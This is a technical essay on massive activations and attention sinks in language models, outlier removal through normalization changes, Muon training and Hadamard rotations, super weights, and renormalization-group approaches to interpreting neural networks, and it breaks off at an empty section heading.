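Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 entries, of which one is 1,000 and the others are 1 or −1. Normalization reduces the large entry to 63.9 and the others to 0.064 in size. Any two tokens with the same large entry have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, whatever the signs of their small entries. In Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues measured similarities close to 1 between tokens that were quite different before the jump. In effect, the model has a constant vector available in every text.

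The attention weights of a head must sum to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. This constant vector can give the weight a place to go. It produces nearly the same key every time, and in some heads the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than any other, which makes the token carrying the vector an attention sink. The calculation of the averaging threshold treats keys as random draws, so it does not describe this token's key.

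*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes attention sinks and residual sinks as serving the same function. Both occur where normalization makes the size of each entry depend on the others, so a network can use either a huge entry in the residual stream or a large attention weight to scale down the rest.

### The same model with different normalizations

To test which parts of the design matter, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. They give the usual amount of training text as 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, total only 10 billion. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave, on average, more than 30% of its attention to one token in the first half of a 64-token text.

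| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Second normalization, with only queries and keys normalized at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
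| Attention gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Attention gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss measured only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

A second normalization limits how much one block can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh applies a bounded S-shaped function to each entry separately, so a huge entry no longer shrinks the others and producing one has little benefit. With these three changes, the largest activation fell by a factor of 7 to 41, while perplexity stayed between 9.8 and 10.1.

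The feed-forward design matters less. Activations still reached 637 in a model with only attention layers, and 688 in one whose feed-forward blocks were single linear layers. Without a nonlinear feed-forward block, the activations built up over several layers rather than in one jump.

Most sink heads survived the changes to normalization, so attention sinks do not require massive activations. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) likewise reports a strong sink in a model whose residual stream vectors were much shorter than usual. Massive activations can also occur when few heads are sinks. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at later positions, the largest activation rose to 38,470 while the share of sink heads fell to 13%. They conclude that sinks mainly help with short contexts. But they counted sinks in texts of 64 tokens, and the training loss had excluded such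 early positions, so part of the drop may come from how they tested the models.

The table gives only the largest activation, so we can't calculate a dominance share from it. If the other 4,095 entries had a typical size of 1, a largest entry of 3,818 would account for 99.97% of the squared length, one of 520 for 98.5%, one of 153 for 85% and one of 92 for 67%. A fortyfold reduction in the largest value can therefore leave one channel dominant. Sun and colleagues don't report the typical sizes, so the actual shares may be higher or lower.

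They also don't report the spread across random seeds, so the small differences in perplexity could be chance. Perplexity is their only measure of quality, and it barely changes under some kinds of damage, as removing DeepSeek-R1's super experts showed.

### Gates that replace a sink

An attention gate multiplies the output of attention by a factor calculated from the current token. With a gate for each head or channel, the model can reduce a head's output directly instead of sending the head's attention weight to a sink. Sun and colleagues found that such gates removed most sinks and reduced the largest activation to about 200. A fixed gate, which applies the same factors to every token, left most sinks in place and only halved the largest activation, so the benefit comes from adjusting the factor to the token.

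*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) suggests that the function of massive activations is harder to remove than the activations themselves. Vemula split the residual stream into a part that intermediate calculations could overwrite and a protected part from which the model read its answer. Models with 160 and 290 million parameters still formed the usual outlier at the first token, inside the protected part. This is evidence against the explanation that massive activations exist only because one vector has to serve both purposes.

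Vemula takes this as a sign that massive activations are functional, whereas Sun and colleagues call them an artifact of the usual design. The experiments conflict less than the interpretations, because Vemula changed where a model stores its answer, while the gates gave models another way to control the size of a signal. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* also reports that gates reduce outliers without hurting performance, but that removing normalization outright hurts performance or stability. A network may need some way to rescale its signals without needing a huge entry in one channel.

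### Which channel becomes large

The channels that carry the massive activations can differ between training runs of the same architecture. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m with different seeds. The three largest channels were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The number of large channels, the layer where they first appeared and the position of the sink token also varied.

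The top channels settle early in a run. In Pythia-410m, the final top three had taken those ranks by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and kept them. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the top channel changed from 221 to 308 to 207 before settling by about step 5,000 of 40,000. The top three also stayed the same across ten unrelated texts, so measuring one trained model on more texts would not show how much the channels differ between runs.

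A massive activation appears reproducibly across runs, but its channel number depends on random events early in training and so does not self-average. McClendon and colleagues could not identify what distinguishes the channels that stay large from those that later collapse.

### Weight decay and the size of the peak

McClendon and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay by continuing to train the 51-million-parameter model from a point near the peak of its activations. The median activation of the sink token kept rising without weight decay. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined. The largest activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it leveled off rather than falling.

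They also repeated the continuation with four strengths of weight decay and a declining learning rate. With stronger decay, the largest activation peaked earlier and lower, at a height roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay. Quadrupling λ therefore halves the peak. This is what a simple balance would give. If training enlarges an activation of size m at a rate c/m, and decay shrinks it at a rate λm, the two rates are equal when

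m = √(c/λ)

McClendon and colleagues inferred the rate c/m from the measured peaks, so the formula summarizes their data but does not test the balance independently. In Sun and colleagues' run without weight decay, the largest activation was 3.2 times that of the standard model, which is consistent with the balance.

The balance does not explain why the activation declined after its peak. At the usual decay strength, the total length of the weights that feed the largest channel kept growing, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues do not know why.

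### Small models without isolated outliers

When McClendon and colleagues removed the largest channel from the 51-million-parameter model, the root mean square of the sink token changed by about 5%. If the other channels stayed the same, the removed channel's dominance share, meaning its fraction of the squared length, was about 10% (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). That is large for one of 512 channels, but the other channels together held about 90%.

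The token's overall size affects training because normalization also scales gradients. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so it receives gradients from all of them, and normalization divides these gradients by the token's root mean square. A large vector therefore prevents large updates. When McClendon and colleagues removed single large channels, the product of gradient and root mean square stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. It was 0.94 for the largest channel, so the protection came from the combined size of many channels.

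Training also appears to regulate this combined size. The researchers doubled the weights feeding the largest channel, and within 300 steps training removed 73% of the resulting excess in root mean square. When they instead enlarged the top 16 channels to produce the same excess, training removed 71%.

McClendon and colleagues caution that these tests may not apply to larger, fully trained models. In the small model, channel sizes form a continuous range, so the largest channel can be compared with others of similar size. In fully trained Pythia models, a few channels are far larger than the rest. The researchers measure this gap as the largest ratio between consecutive sizes among the top 15 channels. In Pythia-410m, the ratio rose from near 1 early in training to about 17 at the end.

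Between training steps 16,000 and 143,000 of the same model, the top three channels' share of the squared length rose from 55% to 99%. Setting all three to zero would reduce the root mean square by about 33% at the earlier step and 90% at the later one. At the later step, the largest channel must hold at least 33% of the squared length, so removing it would reduce the root mean square by at least 18%. The 5% figure comes from a small model after a short training run and is a poor estimate for a finished language model.

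Even isolated channels can compensate for one another. In Pythia-410m at training step 16,000, removing any one of the top three channels reduced average attention to the first token by at most 0.015. Removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Qin and colleagues found similar groups of critical neurons, whose members mattered only when several were missing.

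### Pre-training without outliers

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent outliers from forming. They started from evidence that Adam, the standard training method and the basis of AdamW, favors individual channels. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. The update therefore depends on the coordinates, because rotating the channels mixes the gradients and changes their individual sizes.

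Park and colleagues made three changes:

- They replaced Adam with Muon for most of the network. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and gives its update roughly the same strength in every direction that the gradient contains. If someone rotated the channels, the update would simply rotate with them.
- They gave each normalization step one adjustable scaling factor instead of one for each channel.
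- They added a trainable matrix after the input embeddings and another before the output layer, to spread any outliers from these parts over many channels. Adam still trained the embeddings themselves.

They measured outliers with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and large if a few values are extreme. For N values with mean zero, it equals N/P − 3, where P is the participation ratio, the number of values that effectively contribute. After training on 100 billion tokens, the excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam, 1,575 with Muon alone, and 0.04 with all three changes. Muon with only one of the other two changes gave 67 or 703, depending on the change. For a million activations, P would be about 550 at an excess kurtosis of 1,819 and about 329,000 at 0.04.

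The changes made training about 2% longer and lowered the average score on ten benchmarks from 41.5 to 41.4. Park and colleagues then trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and it remained free of outliers throughout. After rounding to 4 bits, it scored 35.7 on average, compared with 26.5 for an Adam-trained model of the same size. This is strong evidence that extreme channels are not inevitable at that scale, though they did not test other sizes.

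The model without outliers still had attention sinks. In the Adam-trained model, a few query and key channels in the sink heads had very large values, and most tokens received strongly negative scores. In the model without outliers, many channels contributed to the sinks, no single one stood out, and the scores were more balanced.

### Rotating the coordinates

A researcher can also remove outliers from a trained model, without retraining it, by multiplying its activations by a scaled Hadamard matrix. A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular to one another. Dividing every entry of a 4,096-row Hadamard matrix by 64 makes it preserve lengths. Multiplying this scaled matrix by a vector with one entry of 1,000 and zeros elsewhere gives 4,096 entries of 15.6 or −15.6. The dominance share falls from 100% to 0.024% and the participation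 ratio rises from 1 to 4,096, but the vector's length is still 1,000.

*QuaRot* (2024) applies such a rotation to the residual stream and builds the inverse rotation into the weights that read from it. For a vector x, a rotation Q with transpose Qᵀ, and a weight matrix W,

(xQ)(QᵀW) = xW

so the next layer computes the same result as before. The normalization step causes no difficulty once neighboring matrices have absorbed its scaling factors, because it then depends only on the vector's length. The rotated network is the same function as the original, but its residual stream has no outlier channels. After rounding to 4 bits, it kept 99% of the original accuracy on zero-shot tasks.

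Engineers describe the aim of such rotations as incoherence, a term that *QuIP* (2023) introduced to the quantization of language models. As *QTIP* (2024) defines it, a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns is μ-incoherent if

max |Wᵢⱼ| ≤ μ ‖W‖ / √(mn)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The right-hand side without μ is the root mean square of the entries, so the smallest possible μ is the ratio of the largest entry to a typical one. The dominance share of the entries is then

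D = μ² / (mn)

and a low μ means that no entry stands out.

A Hadamard matrix alone does not guarantee this, because it can turn a vector of equal entries into one with a single nonzero entry. *QuIP#* (2024) therefore flips the signs of the entries at random before applying the matrix. The bound in *QTIP* guarantees with 99% probability that a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a μ of at most about 45 after the rotation, compared with 4,096 for a matrix with only one nonzero entry. The guarantee holds for any starting matrix, including one with a super weight, and limits the dominance share to about 0.012%.

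### A direction that still dominates

Rotation spreads a large entry over many channels, but it cannot change how much of a vector lies along a given direction. In the vector with one entry of 1,000 and 4,095 entries of 1 or −1, the large entry accounts for 99.6% of the squared length. After rotation, every entry is about 16 in size, with some variation from the small entries. The direction that was a single axis now involves all 4,096 channels, but the vector's component along it still accounts for 99.6% of the squared length.

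Dominance by a coordinate means that one channel holds most of the squared length, while dominance by a direction means that one combination of channels does, possibly with every channel weighted equally. The same distinction applies to incoherence of a Hessian, a matrix that describes how much rounding errors in different directions harm the result. *QTIP* calls a Hessian incoherent if none of its important directions lies close to a single axis. One direction may still matter a thousand times more than the others, because rotating a Hessian to make it incoherent leaves its eigenvalues unchanged.

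The dominant direction still makes rounding harder after a rotation. Four bits provide 16 levels. In the original vector, the levels must span −1,000 to 1,000, so they are 133 apart and the entries of size 1 are lost. After the rotation, the entries lie between about −19 and 19, so the levels are about 2.6 apart. Without the dominant component, the entries would lie between about −4 and 4, and the levels would be 0.5 apart.

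*OffQ* (2026) reports that activations retain a large variance even after the best available rotations, which makes 4-bit calculations unreliable. Its method handles the dominant component separately before rounding the rest, using a rotation that turns the outliers into a common offset for each group of channels and then absorbing that offset into the zero point of the number format.

The same distinction limits what can be concluded from the results of Park and colleagues. Excess kurtosis depends on the coordinates, so a near-zero value does not rule out a dominant direction spread over many channels. Training with Muon could in principle have produced one. Vector lengths and eigenvalues would be more informative. The short vectors in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* are better evidence that a sink can form without an unusually large component in any direction, but they come from a different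 model.

A dominant direction can also restrict what a model does. Shi and colleagues found that once a massive activation had formed in Qwen3-4B, the vector of the token that carried it pointed in nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. They weakened this constant component by masking the channels with the largest normalization factors before attention. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose slightly on all five benchmarks, for example from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU and from 86.7% to 87.5% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Reducing a direction's dominance can therefore help a little, though gains this small need confirmation on other models.

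### Whether super weights disappear too

A rotation can remove a super weight without changing what the network computes. Suppose a super weight multiplies a large intermediate number and adds 1,000 to one channel of the residual stream. After a Hadamard rotation of the stream, 4,096 weights together produce this addition, each with 1/64 of the original weight's magnitude. Setting one of them to zero would reduce the activation along the old axis from 1,000 to about 999.76 and change each of the other old channels by about 0.24, so no single weight would be indispensable for that activation.

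However, all 4,096 weights would still start from the neuron that supplies the large intermediate number, so removing that neuron would still remove the whole activation. A rotation cannot spread this neuron over its neighbors as easily, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and would give different results in rotated coordinates. The super weight therefore depends partly on the choice of axes, but the activation's dependence on one neuron is part of the trained function.

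Retraining might also remove the dependence on a few weights, because a model without massive activations has no dominant product like the one in Llama-7B. But when Llama-7B's super weight was removed, restoring the massive activation repaired only part of the damage, so the weight must also have acted in other ways. The attention sinks that survive in the changed models might still depend on a few weights that produce no extreme value.

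We still don't know whether super weights disappear in the changed models, because neither Sun and colleagues nor Park and colleagues removed single weights from them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) links super weights to activation outliers in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In three of the model's 24 layers, the selected activations were on average 41 to 52 times the typical size, compared with 5 to 10 times in most layers. But the experiment measured dimensions that already had high activations, so it was bound to find large ratios, and it included no model trained to avoid outliers.

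The usual search would not settle the question either. It looks for spikes, so it would find no candidates in a model without them, even if one weight were essential for another reason. Park and colleagues have published their trained models, so a researcher could run a better test by removing weights and neurons from the outlier-free model, singly and in groups, and comparing the damage with that from the same removals in the Adam-trained model. The comparison would have to include harder tasks, such as long mathematical solutions.

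## Renormalization where there is no gap between scales

The stiffness of a layered bar, the mean-field limit of a wide network and the differential equation for a deep one each come from a single averaging step that goes straight from the smallest parts to the whole. This works only if nothing important happens at the sizes in between. Renormalization averages in many small steps instead. Physicists developed it for systems with structure at every size, and some researchers now want to apply it to neural networks.

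### Structure at every size

Suppose a rock has pores of every size from a micrometer to a meter. A cube one millimeter across contains plenty of 10-micrometer pores, but a half-millimeter pore takes up half its width, and a two-millimeter pore doesn't fit inside. The same is true of a cube ten times wider and pores ten times larger, so no cube much smaller than a meter satisfies the left half of l ≪ L ≪ L_mac. The two-scale expansion fails for the same reason, because it drops terms of order ε, the ratio of the fine scale to the coarse one. If the next larger pores are only twice as wide, ε is 1/2 and the dropped terms are too large to ignore.

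A magnet at its critical temperature resembles this rock because it contains patches of aligned atoms of all sizes. In Wiseman and Domany's simulations, the magnetization did not self-average at the critical temperature. Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed a method for these systems in the 1960s and 1970s. Each step begins with coarse-graining, in which the physicist removes the finest details and calculates how they change the interactions among the remaining parts. The physicist then rescales the system, changing the units so that it has the same form as the original. If each step doubles the size of the smallest detail, ten steps cover a factor of 1,024, and no step needs a small ratio.

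### One step on a chain of spins

A spin is a tiny magnet that points up (s = 1) or down (s = −1). In a chain where neighbors tend to align, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K s₁s₂ + K s₂s₃ + K s₃s₄ + …)

where K is the strength of the coupling divided by the temperature. To coarse-grain the chain, we add up the probabilities for both values of every second spin. Spin 2, for example, appears only in the first two terms. If s₁ and s₃ are equal, the sum over s₂ is e^(2K) + e^(−2K). If they are opposite, it is 2. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would make the equal case more likely by a factor of e^(2K′), so we choose K′ to satisfy

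e^(2K′) = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K)) / 2

The remaining spins form a chain of the same kind with half as many members. Rescaling means measuring distances in units of the new spacing. Starting from K = 1, successive steps give couplings of 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013.

This procedure loses no information about the remaining spins. In the original chain, the correlation between spins r sites apart is (tanh K)^r, which is 0.113 for K = 1 and r = 8. After three steps, spins that were eight sites apart are neighbors with a coupling of 0.1137, and their correlation is tanh 0.1137, which is still 0.113.

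### Relevant and irrelevant parameters

A fixed point is a set of parameters that a step leaves unchanged. The chain has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and one at infinite K, where they are all aligned. Near a fixed point, a parameter is relevant if its deviation grows from step to step, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays about the same.

Near K = 0, each step roughly squares K, so a coupling of 0.01 becomes 0.0001, and the coupling is irrelevant. Near the aligned state, the natural parameter is w = e^(−2K), which measures how often neighbors differ. Each step nearly doubles w, so it is relevant, and even a very small w eventually destroys the alignment over long distances. Whether the coupling is relevant therefore depends on the fixed point.

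The central limit theorem has the same structure. Each step adds independent random terms with mean zero in pairs and divides each sum by √2. The variance stays the same, the skewness (a measure of asymmetry) shrinks by a factor of √2, and the excess kurtosis halves. After ten steps, each sum contains 1,024 of the original terms, its skewness is 32 times smaller, and its excess kurtosis is 1,024 times smaller. The bell curve is the fixed point, and asymmetry and moderately heavy tails are irrelevant.

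The mean of independent Cauchy-distributed terms has the same distribution as a single term, so the Cauchy distribution is a fixed point separate from the Gaussian. Renormalization therefore doesn't assume that fluctuations average out, and it can also describe the heavy-tailed networks of Favaro and colleagues.

### A bound on what has been left out

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes renormalization as a basis for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. It is a research agenda without experiments of its own, and it does not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics.

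Greenspan and colleagues say that a coarse-graining method separates scales if microscopic details, such as single weights, can vary within some range without materially changing a chosen coarse behavior. The double inequality for materials instead compares lengths, before anyone calculates an effective property. A method can separate scales in their sense even if there is no gap in sizes. They also want the coarse variables to summarize everything that finer ones could pass on to the rest of the system. The spin chain satisfies this second requirement exactly, since s₂ depends on no other spin once s₁ and s₃ have definite values.

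The guarantee they seek has the form

|X(θ + δ) − X(θ)| ≤ ε for every allowed change δ within the discarded directions

where X is the observable, θ describes the network and ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. The bound is meant to cover even improbable changes with potentially catastrophic effects. Greenspan and colleagues consider a probabilistic version reasonably achievable and describe the strict one as the ideal.

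An average-case bound can hold in practice even when the worst case is much larger. Suppose an observable changes by 0.001 per unit along each of a million discarded directions. A random change of total length 1 typically moves it by about 0.001. In the worst direction, where all the small effects add up, a change of the same length moves it by 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1, which is a thousand times as much.

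### Choosing a scale and a distance

A coarse-graining method needs an order in which to remove details. For networks, Greenspan and colleagues list several quantities that could set this order, including the eigenvalues of a kernel, the length of a stretch of text and the noise level in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. If there is a single right scale, they expect it to combine several of these. They exclude width because it determines a network's general regime rather than ranking the details inside the network.

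Interpretability tools add a scale of their own. For example, a sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might stand for scientists in general, but it can split into separate features for Einstein and Turing when the autoencoder has more features. Greenspan and colleagues argue that a tool's finest resolution should match the finest structure the network has learned.

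The method also needs locality, a rule for which components count as close to each other. This could be the distance between words or pixels, or a measure of how similarly the network represents two inputs. A poor choice produces a description in which everything interacts with everything else. This can happen even in a simple physical system such as a square lattice, where removing spins creates couplings between more and more distant spins, unlike in the chain. Greenspan and colleagues point out that one can delete those couplings by hand, but the simplified lattice no longer preserves the observables exactly.

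Much of this remains unproven. Researchers still have to find suitable scales by experiment. Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why networks should have the fixed points that many results in physics depend on. They expect rigorous bounds to come first in toy models. They warn that these bounds may weaken in realistic settings, where the calculations may also require too much computation.

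They also mention parameters that physicists call dangerously irrelevant, which shrink under coarse-graining but cannot be left out. For example, suppose a magnet with magnetization m has energy −m² + um⁴, which is lowest at m = 1/√(2u). If coarse-graining reduces u from 0.01 to 0.0001, the preferred magnetization rises from about 7 to about 71, and setting u to zero would make it infinite.

### Learning curves near a fixed point

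A learning curve shows how the loss falls as the amount of training data grows, and it often follows a power law. Power laws are also typical of fixed points. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) connect learning curves to fixed points for very wide networks, whose kernel stays nearly fixed during training.

The kernel divides what the network can learn into patterns, ranked k = 1, 2, 3 and so on by their eigenvalues λₖ. Peraza Coppola and colleagues assume that λₖ falls as k^(−(1+α)), as it does for many real datasets, and that the squared strength of each pattern in the target function falls as k^(−(1+β)). With P training examples and a noise level of κ, the network learns a fraction

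λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

of pattern k. It learns the patterns well up to a rank of about (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)) and largely misses those beyond it. For α = 0.2 and κ ≈ 4, this threshold is about 100 for 1,000 examples and about 56 for 500.

This procedure uses rank in place of length. Each step removes the highest-ranked patterns and rescales the ranks of the others, and the procedure stops at the threshold. Peraza Coppola and colleagues describe finite-width networks by adding a weak interaction between patterns. The same term can represent a change to the loss function.

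In physics, a single exponent usually determines how fast such an interaction grows. In this model, the interaction links patterns of all ranks, and the ranks are whole numbers, so different contributions grow at different rates. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the exponent with a "scaling interval" from 2β − 1 to 2β. If α is 0.2 and β is 1.2, removing half of the patterns multiplies the interaction's effect by 2.6 to 5.3, so the interaction is relevant.

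More data raises the threshold, which leaves fewer steps over which the interaction can grow. Networks with different interactions therefore become more alike as the dataset grows, and all approach the fixed point that has no interactions. This is a form of what physicists call universality, in which systems that differ in their details behave alike on large scales.

Convergence to this fixed point can be very slow. For α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the values in their simulations, and with κ and the interaction held fixed, the slowest-falling part of the loss decreases as P^(−1/6) and its largest correction as P^(−1/3). The ratio of the correction to that part falls only as P^(−1/6), so making it ten times smaller takes a million times as much data.

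Peraza Coppola and colleagues compared their predictions with simulations of noisy training that ran for 50 million steps. The renormalized equations matched the errors in individual patterns better than either the theory without interactions or a simple first-order correction. The remaining deviations were mainly near the threshold between learned and unlearned patterns. The researchers also used the equations to adjust κ and the interaction so that a system with 500 examples reproduced the errors of one with 1,000, for the patterns that both could represent.

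This is a quantitative use of renormalization, but it covers only networks with weak interactions. The theory derives the power law in the learning curve from power laws it assumes for the data, and doesn't explain where the data's power laws come from. The flow equations also change with the number of steps already taken, so they have no interacting fixed point of the usual kind, such as the one that describes a magnet at its critical temperature. Because the predictions are averages over datasets and training noise, they don't bound the error for a particular input.

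### Merging neurons in a grokking network

Some small networks memorize their training examples long before they start to answer new questions correctly, a delayed generalization known as grokking. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied renormalization directly to the neurons of such a network.

Their network has one layer of 500 hidden neurons and learns to add two numbers modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after division by 97). It trains on half of all possible pairs. In 30 runs with different seeds, test accuracy reached 99% between epochs 170 and 182 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Average accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, which Chen and colleagues treat as the critical point.

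The neurons have no natural order, so Chen and colleagues made one. They calculated how strongly the loss couples each pair of neurons. The coupling is strong if the two neurons respond to the same examples and have similar outgoing weights, relative to the size of their weights. They then lined up the neurons with strongly coupled ones close together, and merged neighbors in pairs to get 250 blocks. The coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their neurons.

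Chen and colleagues reduced the resulting table of couplings to two numbers, the average strength between nearest neighbors and between second-nearest neighbors. From 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, they fitted a linear rule for how one merging step changes these two numbers near the critical point. Deviations grew by a factor of 1.57 in one direction, and by a factor of 1.62 with a change of sign in the other. They attribute the change of sign to keeping only two couplings.

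The two growth factors determine five critical exponents, which describe how quantities change near the critical point. Chen and colleagues also measured each exponent directly from training runs.

| Exponent | From merging neurons | Measured directly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the loss between runs | 0.556 | 0.549 | 1.2% |
| Total squared weight after the transition | 0.503 | 0.545 | 8.3% |
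| Variance of the total squared weight | 0.438 | 0.480 | 9.7% |
| Correlation length | 1.444 | 1.400 | 3.1% |
| Response to weight decay | 1.870 | 2.001 | 7.0% |

In another 350 runs with seven different moduli, Chen and colleagues rescaled the accuracy curves with the predicted correlation exponent, 1.44, and the curves nearly coincided. The exponent that gave the best match was 1.50 for the accuracy curves and 1.39 for the times at which runs reached 50% accuracy, both close to the prediction.

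This agreement is less convincing than it looks. The fit weights the central data point so heavily that the 65 points are equivalent to about 2.3 equally weighted ones, yet it estimates three unknowns for each coupling. The direct measurements of the first three exponents each cover only about a threefold range of distances from the critical point, which is too narrow to establish a power law. The variance of the total squared weight also peaked at epoch 118 rather than 145.

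The constructed line is only weakly local. The closest 2.5% of pairs are 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the most distant 2.5%. Chen and colleagues compared this with a random ordering, in which coupling does not decay with distance. But an ordering chosen to bring strong couplings together should produce some decay even if the couplings are random, so a better control would apply the same procedure to shuffled couplings.

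Whether the directions are relevant also depends on how one combines the couplings of a block. If Chen and colleagues had used the mean of the four couplings instead of the sum, both growth factors would be a quarter as large, about 0.4, and both directions would be irrelevant. They have a reason to use the sum, which is the coupling that results when both neurons of a block change by the same amount. But physicists usually make such choices by requiring a fixed point, and Chen and colleagues do not show that their critical point is a fixed point.

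Even taken at face value, the result doesn't justify leaving anything out, because both directions are relevant. The reduction from a 500 × 500 table to two numbers was chosen before the fit, so the fit can't show that the discarded couplings can be ignored.

### A gap in the spectrum or a steady decline

Another approach is to measure how strongly each combination of parameters affects what an observer can see. Fisher information does this by measuring how much the probabilities of the observations change when a parameter changes slightly. If one observation carries Fisher information I about a parameter, an unbiased estimate from n observations has a standard error of at least 1/√(nI). For many parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix whose eigenvectors are combinations of parameters and whose eigenvalues measure how well the data can determine each combination.

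Benjamin Machta and colleagues connected renormalization with ordinary modeling in 2013. They considered particles that hop along a line, with a separate parameter for the probability of each hop length. All of these parameters affect the visible pattern after one hop, but only a few combinations of them still matter after many hops.

A short calculation shows why. If the hops are independent and nearly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1, a particle's position after t hops carries roughly t^(2−n)/n! of Fisher information about the nth cumulant of a single hop. The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance, the third measures asymmetry, and the fourth measures the weight of the tails.

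| Property of a hop | Information after 1 hop | Information after 100 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 100 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Asymmetry | 0.17 | 0.0017 |
| Weight of the tails | 0.04 | 0.000004 |

With 10,000 particles, an observer could determine the mean to within about 0.001 after 100 hops, but the fourth cumulant only to within about 5. The diffusion equation, which contains only the mean and the variance, is therefore accurate enough. But no single gap separates the eigenvalues that matter from the negligible ones. Each value in the last column is 200 to 400 times smaller than the one above it, and the tolerance determines how many to keep.

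Machta and colleagues found a similar compression at the critical point of the Ising model, a lattice of spins like the chain above. When they observed only the coarse pattern of spins, they had less information about most combinations of couplings but could still measure the relevant ones.

In trained networks, the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, often drop after the first few and then decline over a long range with no natural cutoff. Levent Sagun and colleagues reported in 2016 and 2017 that the Hessian has a few large eigenvalues in small classifiers, while most of the others lie close to zero. Rubing Yang and colleagues found in 2022 that, in networks trained on typical classification datasets, the eigenvalues of both the Hessian and the Fisher information matrix are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude.

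These results come mainly from image classifiers, so they may not carry over to large language models. The inputs and the weights can also have quite different spectra. Without a gap, leaving out the tail of a spectrum can be justified only if the eigenvalues fall steeply. The power laws that Peraza Coppola and colleagues assume for kernels fall much more slowly than the eigenvalues for diffusion. With α = 0.2, keeping the first 1,000 eigenvalues leaves out about 22% of the total, and leaving out only 1% requires keeping nearly six billion.

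Greenspan and colleagues describe Bayesian renormalization, a method from 2023 that discards the parameter combinations with the least Fisher information. Its developers have used it to remove parameters from a toy autoencoder. However, the ranking of parameter combinations depends on the units of the parameters. If a network computes y = abx, then a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function. The output is equally sensitive to both weights in the first case, but 100 times more sensitive to b than to a in the second. Since Fisher information depends on the square of the sensitivity, its values for the two weights then differ by a factor of 10,000. A gap in the spectrum can therefore come from how the network is parameterized.

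### Where the super weight would end up

Llama-7B cannot be coarse-grained in the simplest way, by keeping the largest weights and treating the rest as noise. Yu and colleagues removed some weights larger than the super weight with little effect, so any cutoff that discards those weights also discards the super weight. Rotating the coordinates makes the problem worse because it spreads the same influence over thousands of weights of ordinary size.

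This rules out size as a measure of relevance, but it doesn't refute Greenspan and colleagues, who define relevance by the effect on an observable. Removing the super weight shows that it is relevant to perplexity by that definition. Fisher information may detect it too. A small change to a weight is multiplied by the weight's input, so an input 500 times the typical size makes the squared sensitivity of the output 250,000 times larger. Later normalization could remove much of this sensitivity, though, because a massive activation still dominates its vector when it is slightly smaller.

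Fisher information and the Hessian describe only small changes, and some components matter only when several fail completely. In Llama-3.2-1B, Qin and colleagues could switch off any three of four critical neurons with little harm, while switching off all four raised the loss by about 11.4. A simple formula with this behavior is

loss increase = 11.4 (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)(1 − a₄)

where each a is 1 for a working neuron and 0 for one that is switched off. When all four neurons work, every first, second and third derivative of this formula is zero. A method based on the Hessian would put all four neurons among the discarded directions. Reducing each of them by 10% would raise the loss by only 0.001, yet removing them together would destroy the model. A useful bound therefore has to state how large the permitted changes are and has to cover changes to many components at once.

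The choice of observable also matters. With a generous tolerance for perplexity, someone could have classed DeepSeek-R1's super experts as irrelevant, even though the model loses nearly all its mathematical ability without them.

### Inputs that nobody tested

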